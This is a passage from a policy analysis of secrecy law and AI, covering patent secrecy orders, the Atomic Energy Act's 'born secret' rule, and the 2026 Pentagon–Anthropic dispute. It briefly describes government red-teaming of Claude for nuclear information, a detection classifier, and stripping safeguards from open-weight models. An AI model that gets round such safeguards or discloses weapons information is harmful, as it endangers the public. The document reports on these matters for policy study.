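The closest precedent for a secrecy order on AI research comes from cryptography, where civilian researchers also began to produce work that the government considered sensitive. In April 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, obtained secrecy orders on two civilian inventions.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a device to protect computers from intruders, with help from a National Science Foundation grant. The foundation that manages the university's patents applied to patent it in October 1977. In April 1978, Davida, a graduate student and the patent foundation received a secrecy order. It did not explain why the device was dangerous, how long the order would last or how to appeal.

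The order was almost impossible to follow at a university. Davida first heard about it by telephone, while students in his office could overhear. He had to name everyone who had received his technical report, but the department may have sent copies to anyone who asked. He worried that if the idea spread, he would have to prove that he was not the source.

The university's chancellor wrote to the National Science Foundation for help. Before the foundation replied, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story, the *New York Times* picked it up, and within days newspapers across the country carried it. The order was lifted in June, less than two months after it arrived.

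Publicity probably ended Davida's order, since no appeal or court case did. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later gave Congress a somewhat different explanation. He said that the order was a well-meant attempt to enforce a limit that researchers had already passed, and that a middle-level employee had been able to make the decision. Both explanations could be true, because without the newspaper coverage senior officials might never have looked at what the employee had done.

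The NSA may not have had the right to request the secrecy order. If a government agency has a property interest in an invention, the Act lets only that agency request secrecy. The House Committee on Government Operations criticised the Patent Office for showing applications to other agencies when an agency such as the National Science Foundation had an interest in them. It is unclear whether the foundation's grant gave it a property interest in Davida's device, because nobody had settled what "property interest" covers.

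The second order covered a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios, invented by Carl Nicolai and two others. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in 1980. Inman said his staff had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and that decisions under the Act had to be quick. He also said the fight had been good advertising, since customers could assume that a device the NSA wanted to suppress worked.

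The NSA's director also said that if Davida had published in an academic journal, there would have been "no question of a secrecy order". Davida came under the Act because his university wanted a patent. A researcher who wasn't seeking a patent could have published the same ideas without asking permission.

### Secret patents in China

China's Patent Law allows secrecy on wider grounds than the American Act. Under Article 4, an application goes through separate secrecy procedures if the invention concerns national security or other major national interests and needs to stay secret. As with the State Secrets Law, those interests need not be military.

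China has two kinds of secret patent. If the invention concerns defence, a specialised defence patent office examines the application, and the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), the civilian patent office, then grants a national defence patent. If secrecy is needed for some other major interest, CNIPA handles the application itself and can grant a confidential patent.

An inventor in China can own a patent that almost nobody may read, while an American inventor under a secrecy order must wait for the order to end before receiving a patent. Under Chinese regulations issued in 2004, the owner of a defence patent needs official approval to transfer it within China and may not transfer it to foreigners. Government departments can choose organisations to use the invention, normally for a fee. The defence patent office also pays the owner compensation after the patent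 is granted, and it decides the amount. The owner does not have to prove lost sales but has little say over the payment.

China's 2015 rules on science and technology secrets, described in the previous section, forbid any patent, even a secret one, on a result classified as top secret. At the two lower levels, the owner can apply for a secret patent if the body that classified the result agrees.

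Article 19 of China's Patent Law serves much the same purpose as the American foreign-filing licence. Anyone who completes an invention in China, including a foreign company with a laboratory there, must ask CNIPA for a confidentiality examination before seeking a patent abroad. Under rules in force since January 2024, CNIPA has two months to warn the applicant that the invention may need to be secret and four months to decide, and it can extend each period by two months. If no warning arrives in time, the applicant may file abroad. An inventor who skips the examination loses the right to a Chinese patent on the invention, and faces discipline or prosecution if the foreign application discloses a state secret.

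Much less data on secret patents is public in China than in the United States. In 2017 the Chinese military released a first batch of more than 2,000 declassified defence patents, granted under a system dating from the 1980s. China had therefore granted at least that many, but the release does not show how many were still secret or how many belonged to private companies.

Chinese companies and universities file far more AI patents than American ones, so Chinese examiners see a larger share of their country's AI research. Chinese officials also depend less on patent filings to find research that should be secret, because the 2015 rules require developers to protect and report any result that should be a state secret, even if they never file for a patent. The US Invention Secrecy Act does not apply to developers that never file.

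### What patent secrecy can reach in AI

During the Second World War the US Navy developed a copper-based paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months without losing much speed. A Navy patent lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time. A patent application was different, he said, because it "tells the complete story". Similarly, millions of people can use a frontier AI model without learning how its developer trained it. The developer can therefore sell the product and keep the training method secret, whereas a patent would disclose the method to every competitor.

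For this reason the Act does not cover most of what a government would want to hide about a frontier model. Companies do not patent model weights, and they keep many training methods as trade secrets. Test results and accidents are not inventions. A secrecy order also cannot hide that a company is training a large model.

If a company with no government ties keeps its method to itself and later decides to publish, the government has few options. H. Miles Foy, a Justice Department lawyer, said at the 1980 hearings that he thought the government could stop a disclosure if a suitable criminal statute applied, if the person had agreed to secrecy, or, in rare cases, if the danger to national defence was grave. Otherwise, he said, it "may have no remedy at all" against someone with no ties to it. Nuclear information is covered separately by the Atomic Energy Act, which has its own secrecy rules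 and bans patents for inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

AI companies do patent some important methods, but the government may still be too slow to keep them secret. Google applied in 2017 for a patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, and its researchers published the design within weeks. A secrecy order after that would have achieved nothing, and the Patent Office tries to talk agencies out of requesting orders on inventions that are already public.

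An order would also bind only people who know about it. Suppose three laboratories discover the same training method and one applies for a patent. The government could forbid that laboratory to disclose the method, but the other two would remain free to publish it. The first laboratory could probably keep using the method, since the Act punishes disclosure but not use.

American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, including bare mathematical methods, so the Patent Office may reject an application on a new training algorithm. The government could still impose a secrecy order on it. The commissioner of patents told the House committee that agencies request orders because of the harm from disclosure, whether or not the invention is patentable. But the right to compensation begins only when the Patent Office finds that it would grant a patent, so an AI company could be refused a patent and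 barred from publishing, with no claim to compensation.

The Act is much better suited to AI hardware and military systems. Chip designers, sensor makers and defence contractors file many patents, and their inventions are easier to match against a list of sensitive technologies. Likely candidates for a secrecy order include a radiation-resistant chip for missiles, a sensor that finds submarines and software that picks out targets from drone footage. The government would fund many of these inventions, so agencies could often classify them anyway, and the order would mainly stop the patent office from publishing them.

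A secrecy order can outlast the reason for it. In 1963 the US government imposed one on the Conductron Corporation's patent application for radar-absorbing tiles used on the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, partly because the technology had advanced, but the order lasted until 1975. A similar five-year delay for an AI chip would span several generations of hardware.

In 2012 the Patent Office asked for public comments on whether to withhold patents whose publication would harm the country's economic security. The Invention Secrecy Act still refers only to national security. An economic test would have covered more commercial AI, an obvious target, and brought American law closer to China's.

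The published statistics don't show whether any secrecy order covers an AI invention, because they sort orders by agency and type, not by technology. Rehan (2026) claims in *Breaking Silence* that AI patents are now entering the system, but the summary of that claim includes no specific case. If a private AI company received an order, the public might still find out. Davida's order became national news within weeks, and the Damnjanovics challenged theirs in open court.

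## Information that is secret from birth: the US Atomic Energy Act

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has no connection to the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Ordinary classification, by contrast, requires an official to make a decision, and a secrecy order requires an inventor to apply for a patent. No American law makes AI research secret from birth, but the Act probably covers nuclear weapons information that an AI model produces. In 2024 a prominent investor said that US officials had talked about classifying the mathematics behind AI.

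### What counts as Restricted Data

The Act's name for this information is Restricted Data. The definition, which the House Committee on Government Operations reproduced in its 1980 report, covers all data concerning:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of that material to produce energy.

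The only exception is data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category.

Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that the government cannot put information into this category, only take it out. The government also does not have to own or control the information. Ordinary classification does require this, which keeps a private company's AI model outside it.

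The first draft of the 1946 Act, which preceded the 1954 Act, would have restricted only technical information and left basic science free. Legislators struggled to separate the two, and early in 1946 they learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. They decided to control both. This changed little at first, because nearly all the information came from the wartime bomb project and was already secret.

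The Energy Department, which inherited the job from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), must keep reviewing Restricted Data and release whatever it can without undue risk to defence. It can release a whole subject at once, and new results in that subject are then not secret from the start. If the Pentagon agrees, the department can also move information mainly about the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still secret, but agencies handle it like other defence secrets. In 2012 the Energy Secretary asked Congress for the power to return some of this information to Restricted Data because it included sensitive weapon designs, and the House approved the change, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012).

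A person who discloses Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years for someone who only had reason to believe the data would be used that way. The government can also ask a court to forbid a disclosure in advance. But possessing Restricted Data is not itself a crime, and Energy Department officials told the House committee they could not make private researchers submit their work for review. The Act separately requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy to either describe it to the department or apply for a patent within six months.

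### The *Progressive* case

The main court test of the Act came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and had written an article about it for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. In February the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data, and that the magazine could publish if it cut or rewrote those parts. The magazine refused. On 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

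The government argued that Morland had combined ideas that nobody had published together before, and that the combination was dangerous. It did not accuse him of seeing classified documents. The government also tried to distinguish the case from the Pentagon Papers, which it had failed to suppress in 1971. It said that those papers were mostly history, while Morland's article was technical, and that Congress had now passed a law authorising injunctions.

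The magazine's lawyers answered that any diligent reader could find the same information. They said that the Act banned communicating Restricted Data but did not mention publishing it, and that citizens could not know what was restricted. Warren mostly agreed with the government. He could not find some of the article's ideas in public sources, and he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to select and assemble the relevant facts. He held that the law was neither vague nor too broad, but he did not directly address whether information can be secret from birth.

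The case collapsed because another newspaper published much the same information first. In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had sent it in a letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The government obtained a restraining order against a student-oriented newspaper in Berkeley that seemed about to print the letter. But the government did not know that the *Madison Press Connection* also had a copy, which it printed on 16 September. The Justice Department dropped both cases the next day.

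An appeals court had heard arguments in the *Progressive* case four days earlier but never ruled. The trial judge had issued only a preliminary decision, which other courts do not have to follow, so the constitutional question remains open. The government later agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000.

The government also gave away information by suing. Government experts normally refuse to comment on articles about weapon design, but in this case the Defense Secretary swore in a public statement that Morland had correctly described the basic principles of the bomb. If the government sued to suppress an AI training method, every rival would similarly learn that the method was worth copying.

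Energy Department officials nevertheless told the House committee that the Act had worked well, because two courts had granted their requests. Representative Paul McCloskey suggested that the threat of using the law was more valuable to them than the law itself. The department's lawyer replied that this "may very well be true". A cautious company might obey such a law for years without anyone finding out whether it was constitutional. The committee postponed its conclusions about the case because it had not yet received the newly released court documents.

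### Privately developed nuclear technology

For years the AEC avoided deciding whether the Act covered private research. In 1947 the Attorney General wrote that Congress seemed to have meant it to, but he admitted that this was "not lacking in difficulties". In the early 1950s the few companies with access to Restricted Data were contractors whose contracts required secrecy.

The question became urgent in 1960, when several American companies began to explore the gas centrifuge, a machine that could enrich uranium in small, easily hidden plants. The AEC spent much of the decade drafting a regulation for Restricted Data that private companies had generated themselves. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer told the AEC that the department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act applied to such data. The AEC revised the draft several times but never issued it.

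In late 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted the AEC about its research on nuclear fusion with lasers, which had possible uses in weapon design. The Act seemed to make the company's information secret from birth, but the AEC had no regulation to apply to it. Rather than rely on the statute alone, the AEC negotiated contracts that paid companies nothing but gave it a legal basis for controlling what they disclosed.

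The best-known later case is SILEX, a privately developed process for enriching uranium. The Federation of American Scientists first described it as the only case of the government using the Act to classify privately generated information, but later published a correction. The head of the Energy Department's classification office had recalled at least one other case, which involved separating isotopes with lasers, and a former head remembered that some of the KMS work had been classified too. The current head added that the office had long approached companies whose work might need review. In 1972, for example, the AEC published a notice telling anyone who had demonstrated a way to separate isotopes to report it.

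Patent records suggest that the three cases officials recalled are a small part of the total. In 1979 the Energy Department renewed secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications. According to testimony to the House committee the next year, every order that the department sponsored on a private application covered Restricted Data. Some of the owners may have had earlier access to government information, so these may not all have been independent discoveries.

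### What the Act reaches in AI today

The Act does not mention AI, but its definition of Restricted Data depends on what information is about, not on who or what produced it. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model that tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources. The *Progressive* decision supports this view, since the government accused Morland of combining scattered facts, and language models are very good at doing that.

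Zhang and Henderson distinguish between closed and open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model can filter its answers, so the law might treat only particular outputs as secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so it is very hard to prevent the model from revealing the information it contains. If a bomb design can be recovered from the weights, the weights themselves might be born secret, and posting them online might be an illegal and irreversible disclosure.

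Convicting a developer of a crime would be harder, because the government would have to show that the developer at least had reason to believe the information would be used to injure the United States or to help another country. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's public warnings about nuclear risks from AI could count as evidence. This seems like a stretch, because a general warning about future models is very different from knowing that a particular model will disclose a particular secret, and a company that has tested its safeguards can say that it believed they worked. An injunction against releasing the model would be a more realistic threat.

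The same article describes John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. The government then classified his work. Zhang and Henderson expected models to become more likely to come into conflict with the Act as they approached the ability of a physics undergraduate, a level the leading models are now well past.

AI companies have trouble checking their own models for Restricted Data, because they would need to know the secrets to recognise them. They therefore need help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts had been trying since April 2024 to get Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, to reveal dangerous nuclear information.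 They ran these tests in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

In 2025 the two organisations built a classifier, a program that separates ordinary nuclear questions from suspicious ones. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs and helped to check the program's results on more than 300 prompts, which were artificial to protect the privacy of real users. CDO Magazine gives the program's accuracy as 96%, which would mean about a dozen mistakes in 300 prompts. Mistakes matter more in real use, where nearly everyone who asks about reactors or uranium is harmless. The classifier caught some of Anthropic's testers, who were deliberately asking worrying questions and did not know that it was running.

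This testing is voluntary and depends on good relations with the government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, suggested that the order might affect this work. The next section covers the dispute.

A House bill of July 2026, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), would give the testing of AI models for nuclear risks a permanent basis in law. It would have the national laboratories evaluate models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an amount of computing that only the largest developers use. Deseret News (2026) reports that the bill counts "the generation of restricted data" as an AI nuclear incident, alongside events such as losing control of a nuclear weapon. The wording implies that a model can create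 Restricted Data by itself, which fits the idea that the information is secret whatever its source, though the bill would not make AI research secret.

The government could also create a secret model deliberately by training one on Restricted Data. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system set up with Amazon Web Services and authorised to process Restricted Data up to the Secret level. Its first users will be projects from the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science. If a model trained on such data could reproduce weapon designs from it, the model's weights would probably be Restricted Data too.

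### The idea of making AI research born secret

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes this idea, has done the most to publicise it. He and his business partner met Biden administration officials in May 2024 and warned them that regulating AI technology rather than its uses could mean banning certain kinds of mathematics. Fortune (2024) quotes what he called a verbatim account of their reply. The officials supposedly said that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that this research had vanished, and that they could also "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

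This is one man's recollection, from a podcast in which he explained why he was endorsing Donald Trump. He later said the people he met were very senior White House staff, but did not name them. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he told a similar story after the election and called the meetings "absolutely horrifying".

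Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, gave the nearest thing to an official reply in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He said that he had met Andreessen once, that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competition, and that the administration had wanted a competitive industry. The host had played him a clip about startups, not the remark about classification, so Buchanan neither confirmed nor denied that remark.

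Buchanan also mentioned a government report from July 2024, which found no evidence yet to justify restricting open-weight models. The White House was therefore probably not planning to classify AI mathematics that summer, though an individual official could still have made the threat. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that in March 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a video of Andreessen. His reply adds little support for Andreessen's account, because Sacks had not worked for Biden and the video was about centralising control of AI in general.

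The history in the alleged remark is only partly right. The AEC did prevent open research on uranium, plutonium and reactors for years, but in August 1948 it lifted its restrictions on mathematics and much of physics and biology. Government laboratories and contractors continued the closed research, so it did not vanish. The officials would also have been exaggerating their powers. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover AI, and a president cannot classify private research by executive order under the current rules, so they would have needed a new law from Congress.

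No known bill would make AI research born secret. Some writers cite the Atomic Energy Act as a model for AI policy for different reasons. The National Interest (2025) praises the 1954 version for giving a new industry clear, central rules that encouraged commercial development.

### Arguments for and against such a law

The best argument for born secrecy in AI is that a company can discover a better training method and publish it within weeks, before any official has heard of it. Ordinary classification would come too late, even if it applied to private companies. A born-secret rule would cover the method from the first day and give the government time to judge how dangerous it was. Secrecy may also matter more for methods than for chips, because a rival can copy a method without building anything.

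The early history of the atomic bomb shows how valuable one unpublished result can be. In 1940, before the US government imposed any secrecy, American physicists agreed among themselves to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Quist thinks the most important of these papers probably reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

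But the American physicists' silence also helped reveal their secret work. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing in Western journals. He concluded that the Americans were doing secret research and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. If American AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing on a subject, Chinese researchers would probably notice much faster.

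Defining the category would be hard. Restricted Data is at least tied to physical things, since a bomb or a reactor needs particular materials. The mathematics of AI is mostly linear algebra, calculus and statistics, which people also use to forecast the weather and design bridges. A law could cover only methods for training models above a certain size, but researchers often develop these methods on small models and find out later that they work on large ones. Under a born-secret rule, someone might commit a crime by publishing a result whose importance nobody had yet recognised.

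A vague definition would also discourage work that the law was not meant to cover. In 1957 Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress that nobody outside the AEC's declassification division knew for certain which nuclear information was unrestricted. He said outsiders did not dare to publish anything "except what they know to be stale".

The nuclear rule also began when the government controlled nearly all the research. With AI, private companies would have to bring existing staff and products under secrecy. Only people with security clearances can see Restricted Data, so a comparable AI law could force companies to remove many foreign engineers from their main projects, at least until the government had checked them. Some of those engineers would probably move to laboratories abroad. The AEC could not write a workable rule for a handful of private nuclear companies in the 1960s, which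 suggests that writing one for the AI industry would be difficult.

An American law would not stop researchers in China, Britain or Canada from publishing the same discoveries. In 1953 the AEC's director of classification said it was "pointless" to withhold reactor data of a kind other countries had published. If that principle applied to AI, every Chinese paper or open-weight model would leave less of the field worth keeping secret. The law would be most useful for a method known only to the American companies that found it, and that usefulness would last only until someone else found the method.

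Much of the knowledge is also public already, including the basic design of large language models. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams told the House committee that material that had once been public could not "effectively, let alone constitutionally, be later rebottled as a secret". Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to focus on later steps in building a bomb than on the information. That could mean controlling uranium and plutonium, but a dangerous AI model has no equally scarce ingredient, except perhaps large numbers of chips.

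Finally, the law would have to withstand a First Amendment challenge. A statute would put the government in a stronger position than it had in the Pentagon Papers case, where it had no clear authority from Congress. But the magazine's lawyers in the *Progressive* case pointed out that one of the justices in the earlier case had said such a statute must be express and appropriately limited. A law narrow enough to satisfy a court might leave out most of what makes a frontier model powerful, and Congress could not cover that without also restricting a great deal of ordinary science.

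### Whether China has an automatic category

Chinese secrecy law does not seem to have an equivalent of Restricted Data, because officials have to designate each state secret, even one about nuclear weapons. In that respect, the American rule for nuclear information is stricter than China's general rule for secrets.

The difference is smaller in practice, because the duty to protect and report a classifiable result begins before officials decide whether to classify it. A Chinese AI developer could therefore have to treat a new training method as secret from the day it was discovered, much as an American developer would under a born-secret law.

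## Compelling a company: the Defense Production Act and the 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic

The Defense Production Act lets the US president make a company fill government orders or report on its work. Unlike the laws in the previous sections, it does not classify anything or forbid anyone to publish. In 2023 the government used it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to get Anthropic's Claude models without the company's usage limits, but declared Anthropic a security risk instead. Chinese law also obliges companies to help the state, and it adds a duty to keep quiet about intelligence work.

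### What the Act lets a president do

President Truman signed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, but later presidents have used it for much more than weapons. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists its use in response to an energy crisis in California, Hurricane Maria, the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 baby formula shortage. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) criticises it as a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy.

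Title I of the Act contains the power to compel production, in three forms:

1. The president can put a government order ahead of a company's other work. Officials call this a rated order.
2. The president can require a company to accept a contract that it would rather refuse.
3. The president can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence.

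If the Pentagon placed a rated order for Claude, it could get computing capacity before Anthropic's commercial customers. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that agencies regularly get priority this way, including for software. The other two powers are much less tested. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since. Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

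Title VII lets officials demand reports, records and testimony from industry. If a company asks them to keep its answers confidential, they must do so unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defence. An official who wilfully leaks the answers can go to prison for a year. The duty of confidentiality binds only the government, so a developer that reports how much computing power it used to train a model can still publish the figure.

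Congress must renew the Act periodically, and the last renewal before the dispute ran until 30 September 2026. It is unclear whether Congress has since extended the power to compel or added any wording about AI. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described the administration still directing money under the Act in late October. That suggests the law remains in force but does not prove it, because the government can pay commitments it made before a lapse. The dispute with Anthropic may have made renewal harder. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would shatter bipartisan support for it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

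### The 2023 reporting rule

President Biden used Title VII on AI developers in October 2023. In Executive Order 14110, he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

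According to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), the government was ready to start collecting safety test results by January 2024. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The 2023 order gave officials, but not the public, more information about AI development. It also showed how little a president needs to require reports on private AI work under the Act. The duty applied to companies with no government money or contracts, and officials did not have to show that a particular model was dangerous. Republicans attacked the order as overreach, but no court ruled on whether the Act allowed it.

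### The ultimatum

Anthropic was already an important military supplier when the dispute began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic held a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, granted after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

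Claude Gov had looser rules than the commercial product. The Pentagon could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that kill without human control). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all the restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

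Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

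At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also forbade every company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

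The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been testing Claude for nuclear risks, sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its own teams to pause work that used the company's models.

The Pentagon made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws meant to keep foreign adversaries out of government systems. Quartz reported that Anthropic was the first American company to receive it. The Pentagon never issued an order under the Defense Production Act.

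### The case for each side

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. It said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had proposed that officials call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He worried that Anthropic could change a future version without the Pentagon noticing, since nobody can fully inspect how a large model reaches its answers.

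Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but said that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This concern is reasonable, because a commander who has planned an operation around a tool needs to know that its maker won't object halfway through.

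Anthropic argued, partly on technical grounds, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be irreversible. It also believed that requiring surveillance to be lawful was not enough protection, because existing law was written before AI could combine scattered information about millions of people. The company offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

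Anthropic also gave unrebutted evidence that it could not sabotage a model already in use in the way Michael described. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model it has delivered. To improve Claude, it must deliver a new model, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before using. The government later narrowed its argument to the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a new version before delivery.

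The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. The disputed clause therefore probably had less immediate practical effect than either side's public statements suggested, and it mattered more as a precedent for who sets the rules.

### The lawsuits

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, violating the First Amendment, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case covers an adversary who might sabotage a system, and she held that an open disagreement about contract terms is not sabotage. The government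 conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The United States was at war with Iran, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

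On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had looked at much the same events and found no articulable reason to expect sabotage. The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's judgment.

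On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling rejects the much wider ban, which covered other agencies and contractors' private business.

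Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted on 2 March, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, that the courts would throw the designation out. So far the prediction has held in California but not in Washington.

### Could the Act force a company to change its model?

Neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act could give the Pentagon what it wanted. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon could make. It could ask for the existing Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits, or order Anthropic to retrain the model so that it no longer refused certain tasks.

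The first demand is easier to defend. The government could say it wants the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, and one such condition could be that the Pentagon may use Claude for any lawful purpose. Lin's finding that the limits were purely contractual would help the government, because it implies that removing them would not change the product.

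Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it has never sold Claude to the Pentagon without them. The regulations on rated orders let a company refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. But they let the Commerce Department override that refusal, and Anthropic's terms already vary between customers. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government, although neither side has an easy case. Joel Dodge, a Vanderbilt University lawyer interviewed by AP, thinks the government would lose. He points out that no president has used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considers unsafe.

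Forced retraining would be much harder to justify. A rated order normally covers things a company already supplies, and the same regulations let the company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies claim that the Act lets them order entirely new products. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, objects that Congress would have clearly said so if it had intended to grant that power. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, which could describe retraining a model.

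Courts have also become wary of large powers that officials find in vague laws. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, because Congress had not given the government that authority. The Defense Production Act is a stronger basis than the old procedural law the government relied on in that case, since Congress wrote it to direct industry. But Anthropic could argue that training a model involves expressive choices, so an order to remove its safeguards would compel speech. The Supreme Court has protected some choices that companies make through algorithms but has not ruled on the training of language models.

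If Anthropic had received an order, it would probably have obeyed under protest to avoid criminal penalties and, within days, asked a court to suspend the order. The threat could work even without an order, because a company unsure whether it would win may accept the Pentagon's terms rather than risk a long dispute with its largest potential customer.

### Indispensable and dangerous at once

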